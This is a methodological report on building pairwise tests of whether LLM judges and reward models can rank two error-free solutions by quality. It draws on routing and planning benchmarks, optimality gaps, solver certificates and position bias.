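# Measuring whether evaluators can tell better solutions from merely valid ones

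## What the test measures, and why pairs of right and wrong answers do not measure it

An evaluator judges solutions to a task. In artificial intelligence, evaluators include people, LLM judges (large language models prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two) and reward models, which learn from examples to give any answer a numerical score. Developers use evaluators to compare systems, pick one answer from many candidates, and produce the training signal for other models. A weakness in an evaluator therefore affects its rankings and the models it helps to train.

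Research on the reliability of evaluators has mostly dealt with whether they notice errors, such as a false claim, a broken step in a proof, or a bug. Telling a better solution from a worse one when neither contains an error is a separate ability. Suppose a courier firm must visit twenty customers, each within an agreed hour. Two planners each draw up a route that reaches every customer on time, but one route is 100 km long and the other is 110 km. A supervisor who checks the longer route stop by stop finds nothing to correct, so the firm drives 10 km more than it needs to every day.

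Both routes are valid solutions, which means that they meet every stated requirement and contain no error, whatever their quality. (Writers on optimisation call such a solution feasible.) The quantity to keep low, here distance, is the objective, and the optimum is the best value of the objective that any valid solution can reach. A solution's optimality gap is its distance from the optimum, as a share of the optimum. Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, a set of planning problems for language models, write it as

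gap(x) = (f(x) − f(x*)) / |f(x*)|

where f is the objective, x the proposed solution and x* an optimal one. For objectives such as profit, where more is better, they reverse the sign.

The quality gap is the difference in true quality between the two valid solutions the evaluator is shown. If these are routes of 100 km and 110 km, and no valid route is shorter than 100 km, their optimality gaps are 0 and 10%, so the quality gap is 10% of the optimum. If a valid route of 80 km exists, their optimality gaps are 25% and 37.5%, so the quality gap is 12.5%. The evaluator sees the same two routes in both cases, but in the second case both are poor.

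The test is a pairwise comparison. The evaluator receives the task and two valid solutions and names the better one. The tester has computed both lengths, so they know whether the verdict is right. The evaluator's accuracy is the share of pairs it judges correctly, and guessing yields 50%. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from pointwise judging, in which the evaluator sees one solution at a time and gives it a score, for example from one to five. Many reward models work pointwise, so the tester has the model score each solution separately and takes the higher score as its verdict.

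### Benchmarks that pair a correct answer with a flawed one

The established tests of judges also use pairs, but they pair a right answer with a wrong one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from hard questions with known answers, samples several responses to each from one strong model, and grades them. It keeps only the questions that drew both right and wrong responses. From these it forms 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct response and one incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, the judge can't rely much on differences in style. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and is marked wrong if it reverses its verdict or declares a tie both times.

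Jiang and colleagues use the same design for programming, with 5,352 pairs. In their code-generation and code-repair tasks, the good response passes every unit test (an automatic check of a program's output) and the bad one fails at least one. They too discard problems for which every sampled response is correct, and they state that they judge whether code works, not qualities such as readability. Outside programming, *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that assess answers about video, also excludes samples on which all responses are correct, although a test of quality discrimination needs such samples.

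Suppose an evaluator's only skill is finding every error in a solution. It prefers the solution with fewer errors and picks at random when the counts are equal. It scores 100% on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair has an error and the other has none. Neither of the two delivery routes has an error, so it picks between them at random. Its accuracy is 50% whether one route is 10% longer than the other or three times as long. Under JudgeBench's stricter scoring, its accuracy would fall to 25%, because it would have to pick the better route in two independent random choices. If it declared a tie instead of picking at random, it would score zero.

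A judge with a perfect score on right-against-wrong pairs could therefore score anywhere from chance to perfect on pairs of valid answers. This does not show that actual judges fail on valid pairs, since a capable judge may do far more than look for errors. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, prompt a general-purpose model to write its own reference answer and then compare the candidates with it. A judge that had worked out a 100 km route for itself would have grounds for rejecting the 110 km one. But even very high scores on existing benchmarks, such as the near-perfect accuracy on JudgeBench that Jiang and colleagues report for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, do not show whether a judge can identify the better of two valid answers.

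The designers had good reason to use pairs of right and wrong answers, because correctness supplies a label that does not depend on taste. Tan and colleagues hold that a judge should first prefer the response that follows the instructions, then the one that is factually and logically correct, and should consider style only when both responses meet these conditions. Both delivery routes meet them, so under this scheme a judge can choose between the routes only on style, even though one costs the firm more.

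Quality beyond correctness can be hard to label. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proof quality, two annotators disagreed about which of two solutions to a competition problem was more computationally demanding, because one was short but compressed its case checks and the other had more steps, each easier to follow. Distance, cost and running time mostly avoid this problem because a program can compute or measure them, so the test uses routing, planning and code efficiency.

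Research on scalable oversight (methods by which people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check) also emphasizes errors. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), most such methods ultimately aim to help a judge identify errors. The paper provides five datasets of long solutions, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, that experts have confirmed as correct or marked with the errors they contain. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores an oversight method by how much better an AI system fares when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the method scores log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The paper notes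 that a more valuable and a less valuable answer could replace the true and false ones, which would bring the measure close to the subject of this report, but its experiment used school arithmetic problems with one right answer each.

### Opportunity cost

The two routes differ by an opportunity cost, the value of a better alternative that the planner passed over. The loss comes from what the solution leaves undone, so no line of it is wrong.

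Suppose a depot has six parcels and two vans, and sending out either van costs 60. The large van can carry all six parcels, delivering three at 10 each and three at 20 each. The small van can carry only three, but it can deliver the large van's three expensive parcels at 10 each. Assigning each parcel to the van that delivers it most cheaply costs 60 for deliveries and 120 for the vans, or 180 in total. Putting everything in the large van costs 90 for deliveries and 60 for the van, or 150. The first plan costs 20% more, even though each parcel is delivered at the lowest available price. An inspector who checks that plan line by line will approve every line. To find the waste, the inspector has to compare the plan's total cost with that of an alternative the plan doesn't show.

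*AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) builds one of its problem families, Fleet Dispatch, on this structure. It also describes a transit problem on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid route with a shorter travel time than the optimal route but much higher transfer costs. The route's total was 63.3% above the optimum. An evaluator that compared only travel times would have ranked it above the optimal route.

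The problem appears, on a small scale, even in a dataset devoted to errors. A medical reviewer for Recchia and colleagues pointed out that for two questions, the official answer was better than the alternative offered, but an unlisted option would have been best. The researchers flagged both questions so that others could exclude them.

In a pairwise test, the evaluator is shown the better alternative and doesn't have to invent it. It still has to calculate each plan's total objective value, because it can't safely rely on the total reported with the solution. Tso and colleagues recomputed the objective values that six language models had reported for their own solutions and found discrepancies on 20 to 34 of 200 tasks, depending on the model. The median error in those cases ranged from 3.8% to 20.9%. Errors at the upper end of that range are large enough to reverse the order of two routes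 that differ by 10%.

### How often valid solutions fall short

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that language models often produce solutions that are valid but not optimal, at least when they work without an optimisation program. An evaluator that only detects errors can't distinguish these solutions from optimal ones.

Xu and colleagues test models on 240 decision problems from ten families, such as routing, siting and matching. The model starts without the data and must obtain them by calling information tools under a budget, then commit to one decision. Xu and colleagues accepted a problem only if two independently written exact solvers agreed on a single optimum. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid decision in 97.5% of cases and the optimal one in 38.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 96.3% and 38.6%. Well over half of each model's decisions were therefore valid but not optimal.

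Missing information does not explain the shortfall. GPT-5.6 Sol gathered enough data to determine the optimum in about 90% of its runs. Of those runs, 41.6% ended with the optimum, 56.3% with a valid but suboptimal decision, and 2.1% in some other failure. For all seven models in the study, a valid but suboptimal decision was the most common outcome of runs with enough data, accounting for 40.5% to 69.4% of them. Results varied widely by problem family. Four models solved every instance of Basket Assembly, where the task is to cover a list of requirements at the lowest cost, while no model found the optimal transit route in more than 1.4% of attempts.

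Tso and colleagues state the whole problem in the prompt and ask for a solution in one turn. Their 200 tasks cover ten domains of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation. Gurobi, a commercial solver, supplies a proven optimum for each task. A solution counts as optimal if it is valid and within 0.1% of the proven optimum. The table gives averages over six models, with the median optimality gap among the valid solutions.

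| Domain | Valid | Valid and optimal | Median gap of valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
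| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.04% (one solution) |

The paper concludes that validity is the main bottleneck. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied all constraints on only 65% of tasks, while valid solutions averaged 89 to 96% of the optimal value, depending on the model. These results suggest that an evaluator that caught every violated constraint would already provide most of the benefit.

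The six models produced 647 valid solutions. An evaluator that checked only validity would rate them all the same, although 205 were within 0.1% of the optimum, another 88 were within 1%, 164 were between 1% and 5% away, and 190 were more than 5% away.

Most of the large gaps come from facility location and vehicle routing problems. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models follow sensible rules of thumb, such as opening the cheap facilities and assigning customers to nearby ones. These rules produce a valid plan, but the last several per cent of improvement requires a systematic search that weighs fixed costs against running costs and capacity across the whole plan.

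### When the model can write and run code

Computer programs search well, so letting a model write one changes the results. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), a study of solvers written by language models, reports valid but suboptimal answers when the models wrote their own search procedures in Python. Such answers almost disappeared when the generated code called an established solver, which either proved its answer optimal or ran out of time.

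The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026). Baek gave models a full mathematical description of problems in inventory control, queueing and assortment optimisation (choosing which products to offer), a Python sandbox and up to an hour of computing time. In one condition, the model had to return a single algorithm for a whole class of problems before seeing any test instances. In all ten problem classes, GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithms on average either beat the best method in the source papers or came within 0.1% of it.

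Baek then repeated the same request to see how much the results varied. Among the algorithms that ran properly, average performance differed by less than 1.3 percentage points in both versions of an inventory problem with lost sales, and by at most 0.02 points in one of the assortment problems. The main exception was multi-echelon inventory, where a warehouse supplies several stores, with a spread of 6.8 points. An evaluator who picked the better of two of these algorithms would therefore usually gain little.

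GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both this study and AlgoWorlds, with very different results. The most likely explanation is the difference in tools. Xu and colleagues did not allow code execution, and they acknowledge that it might have improved performance. But the problems also differ, so the comparison is not controlled. Baek acknowledges that her findings cover only three areas, all with long research literatures, that the yardstick is often the best published method because no proven optimum is available, and that she cannot rule out that the benchmark instances were in the models' training data.

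Her results also show that the gaps return quickly under less favourable conditions. On six inventory problems small enough to solve exactly, GPT-5.6 Sol's general algorithm produced costs at most 0.14% above the optimum. Costs were 1.7 to 3.3% above it with the algorithm from GPT-5.4, released four months earlier, and 30 to 79% above it with the one from GPT-5.1, released eight months earlier. Without computing time during the request, GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm for one queueing network went from practically optimal to 9.7% above the optimum.

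An evaluator may therefore meet gaps of almost any size, depending on who produced the solutions and which tools they used. Coarse gaps are common when a model plans without a solver or when the candidates come from models of unequal strength. Solutions from a strong model with a computer differ by fine gaps, which can still matter. One per cent of an annual delivery budget of 50 million is half a million. A test that used only coarse gaps would overstate how well evaluators judge fine ones, while evaluators tested only on fine gaps would look useless even for judging coarse ones. Testers need pairs across the whole range so that they can plot accuracy against the size of the gap.

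The test also needs pairs of equally good solutions. For one assortment problem, nine of Baek's repeated requests produced working algorithms, all with the same average revenue to the precision she reports. An evaluator comparing any two of them by revenue should therefore call a tie, and one that regularly picks a winner is responding to something other than quality.

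## Choosing tasks whose best solution is known

The tester has to know which solution in each pair is better and by how much. That knowledge can come from an exact solver's proof, a proven bound, the best value anyone has found, or direct measurement.

### What each source guarantees

An exact solver searches until it has a valid solution and a proof, called a certificate of optimality, that no valid solution is better by more than a small tolerance. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 planning tasks drawn from operations research papers, set Gurobi's tolerance at 0.01%.

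A solver that runs out of time returns the best valid solution it has found, called the incumbent, along with a bound. When the objective is a cost, no valid solution can cost less than the bound. The solver obtains the bound by relaxing some requirements, for instance by letting a plan use half a van, and solving the easier problem. Every plan that is valid for the full problem is also valid for the easier one, so the easier problem's optimum can't be higher than the full problem's. The true optimum therefore lies between the bound and the incumbent's cost.

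That range can be wide. *FrontierOR* ran Gurobi on 900 large instances (tasks filled in with particular data), with one processor core and one hour for each. Gurobi stopped without a certificate on 471 of them, where the median gap between incumbent and bound was 24.3%. Gurobi expresses this gap as a share of the incumbent, so an incumbent route of 100 km would have a bound of 75.7 km. The route could be anywhere from optimal to 32% longer than the optimum.

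A best-known value is the best result that anyone has reported, without proof that nothing better exists. The true optimality gap is at least as large as the gap calculated from this value, and a later solution may beat the record. On the 50 hardest tasks in *FrontierOR*, the valid solutions from eight of the twelve language models were on average better than Gurobi's reference solutions. Researchers don't always distinguish best-known values from optimal ones. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) list a metric called "solution accuracy", which they define as the deviation from either the best-known or the optimal value.

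Direct measurement means running both solutions and recording the result, such as the time a program takes. This ranks the two solutions but doesn't show whether either is the best possible, and running times vary between runs.

A tester needs only the objective values of two solutions to know which is better. A 100 km route beats a 110 km route whatever the optimum is, so the tester can label pairs correctly even on tasks whose optimum is unknown. The optimum is needed to measure how far each route is from the best possible one. If it is known only to lie between 75.7 and 100 km, the difference between these two routes is 10% to 13.2% of the optimum, which is precise enough for most purposes, but the better route could be anywhere from 0 to 32% longer than the optimum. The tester could therefore report that an evaluator notices a difference of 10 to 13%, but not that it can tell an optimal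 route from one that is 10% longer.

### Checking validity and checking optimality

Checking that a delivery route for twenty customers is valid takes one pass along it, to confirm that it reaches each customer once, within the agreed hour. Confirming that no shorter valid route exists is much harder. Even without the delivery hours, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ round trips from a depot through all twenty customers.

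The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. Exact solvers rule out most tours without examining them one by one, but no known method does so quickly on every instance. "Quickly" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved in *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1976) that the problem is NP-complete even when the cities are points on a plane. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all the others, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a belief written as P ≠ NP.

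The problem remains hard even with a good tour in hand. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, studied methods that start from a tour and repeatedly move to a better one until they find no improvement. They proved that, unless P = NP, any such method with fast individual steps will sometimes end arbitrarily far from the optimum. It follows that, unless P = NP, no fast procedure can take any tour and either produce a better one or correctly report that none exists, because repeating that procedure would be a local search with fast steps that stops only at the optimum.

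Checking whether small changes improve a solution can also reveal very little about how good it is. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978), in *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, constructed problems with 8k cities that have exactly one optimal tour and 2ᵏ⁻¹(k − 1)! next-best tours, which can be arbitrarily long. No change of fewer than 3k legs improves any of these next-best tours. With 80 cities (k = 10), there are about 186 million of them, and improving one means replacing at least 30 legs at once. An evaluator that tested only changes to a few legs would approve them all, however long they were. Testing larger changes quickly requires much more computation. Marx, in *Searching the k-change neighborhood for TSP is W[1]-hard*, showed that, under standard assumptions, finding the best tour within a given number of changes of another essentially requires a complete search.

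These theorems concern worst cases, and the 1978 problems are artificial. For many traveling salesman problems with dozens of cities, solvers take only seconds to find the shortest route and prove that it is the shortest, so testers can find plenty of tasks whose best solution is known.

The pairwise test doesn't require the evaluator to solve the travelling salesman problem. With a table of distances, an evaluator can compare two twenty-customer routes by adding up the 21 legs of each, so the difficulty of finding the shortest route doesn't explain picking the longer of the two. Deciding whether a single route is close to optimal is hard unless the tester supplies the optimum or a good bound. A reward model that scores routes one at a time can still order them correctly, as long as its score falls when the length rises.

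### Stated, computable and estimable values

The work of comparing two solutions depends on what the tester shows the evaluator. The same pair, with the same correct answer, can be used in three kinds of test.

In a test with stated values, the tester prints the true total beside each solution. The evaluator only has to read two numbers and know whether higher or lower is better. Errors on such an easy task suggest that the evaluator ignores the objective or lets something else outweigh it. Tso and colleagues found that language models often misreport the objective values of their own solutions, so the tester should calculate the totals independently.

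In a test with computable values, the evaluator sees the routes and the distances but no totals. Comparing two twenty-customer routes then takes 42 look-ups and 40 additions. Legs that appear in both routes cancel out, so if only two legs of each route differ, four look-ups are enough. Testers should record the number of differing legs, because it can make a pair easier or harder to judge at the same quality gap. A wrong verdict may come from an arithmetic error.

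In a test with estimable values, the tester knows the true values but withholds something the evaluator would need to calculate them, so the evaluator has to rely on judgement. For example, it might see a map without distances, or the source code of two programs that it can't run. Perfect accuracy may be impossible. If a map shows distances only to within 5%, no evaluator can reliably detect a difference of 1%.

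### Putting the gap on a scale

The optimality gap is how far a solution x falls short of the optimum, f*, relative to the size of f*. It is (f(x) − f*) / |f*| for minimisation and (f* − f(x)) / |f*| for maximisation. If a best-known value is used in place of f*, the gap can be negative, which means that x is better than the previous best solution.

Relative gaps treat costs and profits differently. A plan that costs twice the optimum has a gap of 100%, while a plan that earns half the best possible profit has a gap of 50%. A log ratio treats the two alike:

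for minimisation: r(x) = ln(f(x) / f*)

for maximisation: r(x) = ln(f* / f(x))

Both plans score ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference between the log ratios of two solutions a and b is |ln(f(a) / f(b))|, because the optimum cancels out. The 100 km and 110 km routes are 0.095 apart whether the best possible route is 80 km or 100 km long. This makes log ratios convenient for tasks without a certified optimum, but they require every objective value to be positive, so they are undefined for a plan that loses money.

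Neither scale is reliable if the objective includes an arbitrary constant. The table compares an optimal plan with one that costs 10 more, under four accounting methods.

| What the objective counts | Optimal plan | Other plan | Relative gap | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving costs | 100 | 110 | 10% | 0.095 |
| Driving costs plus a fixed wage of 900 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Driving costs above an allowance of 95 | 5 | 15 | 200% | 1.099 |
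| Driving costs above an allowance of 100 | 0 | 10 | undefined | undefined |

The firm loses the same amount in every row, and the order of the plans never changes. But a tester using the second row would credit an evaluator with noticing a 1% gap, while one using the third might conclude that the evaluator needs a 200% gap.

The last two rows also show what happens when the optimum is at or near zero, which is common in scheduling, where the objective may be total lateness and a good schedule may have none. Adding a tiny number to the denominator avoids division by zero but makes the gap enormous for a trivial delay. When the certified reference value is zero, *FrontierOR* instead uses an absolute tolerance, which for lateness would be a number of minutes.

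Another remedy is to measure each gap against the distance between the optimum and a simple baseline:

(f(x) − f*) / (f(baseline) − f*)

If a naive plan costs 150 in driving, the plan that costs 110 scores 10/50, or 20%, under all four accounting methods. But the score depends on the baseline. Against a very poor plan that costs 300, the same plan scores only 5%. Testers who use this scale should build the baseline by the same rule for every instance and also report the raw differences.

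### Tolerances and references

Benchmarks often set a limit on the gap and score each solution as a pass or a fail. In *FrontierOR*, a language model reads a description of a planning problem and writes a program to solve it. The program succeeds on an instance if it returns a valid solution no more than 1% worse than Gurobi's and takes no longer than Gurobi. The researchers also recalculated the results with tolerances of 0%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

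Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first and Claude Opus 4.6 second at every tolerance, but some models further down changed places. At a tolerance of 0%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 23.1% of instances and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 22.3%. At 10%, GPT-5.3-Codex led by 28.4% to 27.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex evidently produced more solutions that were slightly worse than Gurobi's. Each lead was about seven of the 900 instances, so the reversal is weak evidence of which model is better.

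Changing the reference had a larger effect. The researchers reproduced the specialised algorithms from the source papers and used their solutions in place of Gurobi's, keeping the 1% tolerance. Regardless of time, Claude Opus 4.6 then met the quality standard on 39% of instances, down from 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 42% to 40%, which put it in second place. When speed also counted, GPT-5.3-Codex took second place from Claude Opus 4.6. A ranking that is stable under different tolerances may still depend on the reference.

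In a test of evaluators, a tolerance also discards the ranking of solutions that the tester wants to study. With a 10% tolerance, solutions 1% and 9% above the optimum both pass, so an evaluator gets no credit for preferring the better one. Testers should keep the objective values and use a tolerance only to define which pairs count as ties.

### Instances without a certificate

The tester must also decide what to do when the solver does not finish. Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026), in *From Intents to Algorithms*, faced this in a study of transport networks, the long-distance links that carry telecommunications traffic. Each request for a connection has a bandwidth, a maximum delay and a priority. The links can't carry all the requested traffic, so an algorithm chooses which requests to admit and along which paths, to maximise the total priority admitted.

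Ojaghi and colleagues calculate optimality gaps only for instances on which the solver has certified the optimum. For the rest, they record the incumbent (the best solution the solver has found) and the bound separately and make no claim about the gap. Treating an incumbent as the optimum could make the gap look smaller than it is. For example, if the algorithm admits requests with a total priority of 90, the solver's incumbent reaches 92 and the unknown optimum is 100, the apparent gap is 2.2% but the true gap is 10%.

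The distinction matters for their results because the methods perform similarly. On 150 certified cases, an evolutionary search for good admission rules achieved 95.8% of the optimal priority on average, against 95.2% for random search and 94.0% for a simple rule that admits high-priority requests first. The evolutionary search also matched the optimum exactly in 50 cases, which could be confirmed only because the optima were certified.

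Dropping the uncertified instances skews the test toward small problems, because those are the ones the solver tends to certify. In a separate test with a two-second limit, the solver certified all five cases at each size for networks of 28 and 56 nodes, three of five at 84 nodes, one of five at 112, and none at 168 or 224. It would presumably certify more with a longer limit. An evaluator might do well on the small problems and poorly on the large ones, for which firms most need help. A tester who only wants to know which of two solutions the evaluator prefers can keep the uncertified instances, since their labels are sound, and leave them out of any statement about distance from the optimum.

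### A checklist for selecting tasks

1. Record how the optimum is known for every instance, and choose the gap formula before collecting verdicts. Otherwise a tester could pick the scale that makes an evaluator look best.

2. Make sure that the solver and the evaluator have the same problem. A certificate covers only the mathematical model that the solver received. When Refai and Ahmed asked a language model to formulate an aircraft assignment problem, the result had an optimality gap of zero although the model had identified only half of the constraints. It had missed the capacity limits, which happened not to affect the answer. On another instance, the same omission could make the supposed optimum invalid. For *FrontierOR*, 15 researchers compared each task's description, solver code and validity checker with the source paper, and the average task needed two to three rounds of repair.

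3. Give the objective only one reasonable reading. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Opti-Agent-Bench*, deliberately describe tasks in loose business language, to find out whether models can work out the mathematics. One example asks for a cutting schedule that minimises waste, on a line that loses about 12 metres of material whenever it changes grade. Suppose plan A leaves 40 metres of offcuts and changes grade three times, while plan B leaves 50 metres and changes once. Plan A is better if waste means offcuts. If it includes changeover losses, plan B is better, by 62 metres to 76. An evaluator could choose either plan for good reason, so the pair has no true order until the tester defines waste.

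4. Where several goals matter, state the trade-off between them. Ojaghi and colleagues wanted shorter delays to count only when total priority was equal. Priorities are whole numbers, so they gave delay a weight small enough that its total effect always stayed below one. With 20 requests the weight is 0.5/21, and delay can change the objective by at most 0.48. Solutions that tie on one goal can still differ on another. In their results, two exact methods reached the same maximum priority. The one that also minimised congestion loaded the busiest link to 93.9% of its capacity on average, and the one that did not loaded it to 97.7%.

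5. Check that the objective can produce small gaps. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, use a scheduling task in which the aim is to fit in as many non-overlapping activities as possible. A simple exact algorithm solves it by repeatedly taking the compatible activity that finishes earliest, so certified optima cost almost nothing. But if the best schedule has five activities, the next-best value is four, a gap of 20%. Such tasks can't show whether an evaluator notices a gap of 2%. Distances and costs usually allow much finer steps. Alam and Rastogi also keep only instances with a single optimal solution, which simplifies marking but rules out pairs of different solutions that are both optimal.

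6. Generate new instances instead of taking them from public collections. An evaluator that has seen a well-known problem during training may recognise the optimal value without comparing anything. The *FrontierOR* researchers looked for this by giving each model the title of a source paper and asking it to describe the problem and the algorithm. Claude Fable 5 supplied accurate, paper-specific details for 103 of 180 papers. Removing those tasks changed its success rate only from 39% to 42%, so knowing the papers seems to have helped it little in writing fast programs. Recalling the optimum would help more in a pairwise test, where the evaluator only has to recognise the better value.

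7. If the evaluator has trained on similar tasks, test it on different sizes too. Alam and Rastogi trained language models to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, and kept the list lengths used for training separate from those used for testing. Even so, accuracy on the final number proved a poor guide to whether the models could solve the problem. Simple features of the lists, such as their length and how often the values rose, predicted most of the variation in the trained models' answers.

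## Building pairs of error-free solutions of unequal quality

Once the tester can compute the quality of any solution to a task, they can assemble pairs of valid solutions that differ by known amounts. The closest existing example is part of CodePrefBench, which Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. It tests whether judges prefer the faster of two correct programs. They started from 121 tasks, each with reference programs ranked from fast to slow, and sampled pairs at intervals of three places in the ranking. This gave 352 pairs, which they labelled by the number of processor instructions each program executes. They removed comments, excluded ties, balanced the order of presentation and gave the judge efficiency as the criterion.

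Two programs three places apart in a ranking may differ in speed by a little or a lot. The tester therefore has to control the difference in speed, not just in rank, and include the equal-quality pairs that CodePrefBench leaves out.

### From candidates to balanced pairs

The tester first collects several candidate solutions to each task, then uses a program to check them against all the stated requirements and discards any that fail. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025), a study of how language models handle hard planning problems, includes two examples of invalid tours of five cities. The tour "1, 1, 1, 1, 1" has the right number of entries but visits only one city, and "1, 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1" has too many entries.

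The checker should be independent of whatever produced the solution. When the model-written programs in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* called an established solver, the most common wrong result was a solution that the study's reference checker rejected, because the model had mistranslated the problem.

The tester next computes the objective value of each surviving solution. This produces a graded set, which is several valid solutions to one task whose true order of quality is known. Eight solutions yield 28 pairs. The tester calculates each pair's quality gap, |f(a) − f(b)| / |f*|, and sorts the pairs into ranges, such as up to 1%, 1 to 2%, 2 to 5%, 5 to 10%, 10 to 20% and 20 to 50%.

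Pairs will rarely fill the ranges evenly. *FrontierOR* compared all 66 pairings of its twelve language models on large instances where both models' programs returned valid solutions. The gaps in quality were considerably narrower than the overall scores suggested, because much of the difference in those scores came from programs that failed to run or broke a constraint. A tester who pools model-written solutions may therefore find many narrow gaps and few wide ones.

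The tester draws the same number of pairs from each gap range, with the same mix of tasks, problem sizes and sources. If the narrow gaps all came from a good solver and the wide ones from a crude rule of thumb, accuracy might rise with the gap only because the evaluator recognises the crude rule's output. The tester should also limit how many pairs come from one task, since pairs that share a solution are not independent evidence. With 100 independent pairs in a range, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

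Finally, the tester adds equal-quality pairs. Some can be exact copies. Others can be one solution written in two ways. For example, a closed tour has the same length when listed backwards or from a different starting city. The hardest pairs are different solutions with the same objective value.

### Order and wording

Some judges favour the first solution shown, and others the second. The simplest safeguard is to show every pair in both orders, as JudgeBench does. A judge that always picks the second solution is then right in one of the two orders and scores 50%, however large the difference in quality.

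Recent studies disagree about how common this bias is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found it in none of seven current LLM judges but in all eight typed decision models tested, which return a probability along with each verdict. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical analysis of judges' verdicts on text summaries, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second position. In the 908 comparisons classed as affected by position, the model chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first summary in both orders once. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such comparisons, and it chose the second summary in both orders in 68 of them. According to the literature review in *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting this bias, sensitivity to order also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. A judge may therefore be consistent when the gap in quality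 is wide but not when it is narrow, so testers need to present pairs in both orders at every gap size.

There are several ways to combine the two verdicts. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to pick the best of several answers, lets the judge state no preference, accepts a preference only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise picks at random. The random pick suits a tournament, which needs a winner, but in a test of the judge it would hide the difference between a judge that wavers and one that always chooses the second position. The tester should therefore store both raw verdicts. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging them over the two orders cancels the effect of position, because each solution appears in each position once.

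The wording of the question must stay the same across all gap ranges. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* presented the same mathematical problems in textbook form and as everyday stories, such as running a lemonade stand, and found that the presentation changed how well language models solved them. If the narrow-gap pairs came as stories and the wide-gap pairs as textbook problems, the tester could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the gap.

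The question should also name the objective and say that both solutions are valid, as in "Both routes meet all the requirements. Which has the shorter total distance?" If the question is only "Which route is better?", the evaluator has to work out what counts as better. That is a reasonable thing to test, but it is a different test, so the tester has to choose one wording and keep it and the permitted answers the same throughout.

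### Where the worse solution comes from

The table compares five sources of inferior solutions.

| Source | Realism | Control of the gap | Telltale traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple heuristic | Moderate | Low: a rule gives only one or a few solutions per task | Characteristic mistakes, such as a long last leg |
| Solver stopped early | High where firms use solvers | Moderate: later stops give smaller gaps, in uneven jumps | Few, if the format is uniform |
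| Local changes to the optimum | Low | High | Most of the solution matches the optimum |
| Weaker language model | High for LLM judges | Low | The model's wording and layout |
| Archived human submissions | High | Moderate, if there are many per task | Comments and naming habits; evaluators may have seen them in training |

A typical simple routing heuristic is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. It tends to skip stray cities and then need long trips to reach them at the end. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that this rule gives worse tours than people do, although most of people's individual moves also go to the nearest city. The rule's tours are therefore realistic in their individual legs but not as a whole.

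Local changes allow the finest control. The tester swaps two cities in the optimal tour, recomputes the length, and keeps the result if it falls in the desired range. However, the evaluator can ignore everything the two tours have in common. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026), a generator of test conversations for judges, avoids this method, arguing that if an inserted flaw is the only difference, the judge can isolate it instead of assessing the whole. It generates the better and worse conversations separately from the same documents, and matches them on topic and on the kind of difficulty the assistant faces. For routes, the tester can get a similar effect by changing different parts of the optimum in each tour, or by taking the two tours from separate runs of a solver.

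Weaker models can produce the kind of solution that LLM judges evaluate in practice, but they don't do so reliably. In *GraphArena* (2024), a benchmark of graph problems, GPT-4o-mini did worse than a greedy heuristic on 99.4% of the larger travelling salesman problems. Some of its tours were probably invalid, since another small model, Llama3-8b, did worse than even random tours 69.4% of the time. A tester using such models may have to discard much of what they produce.

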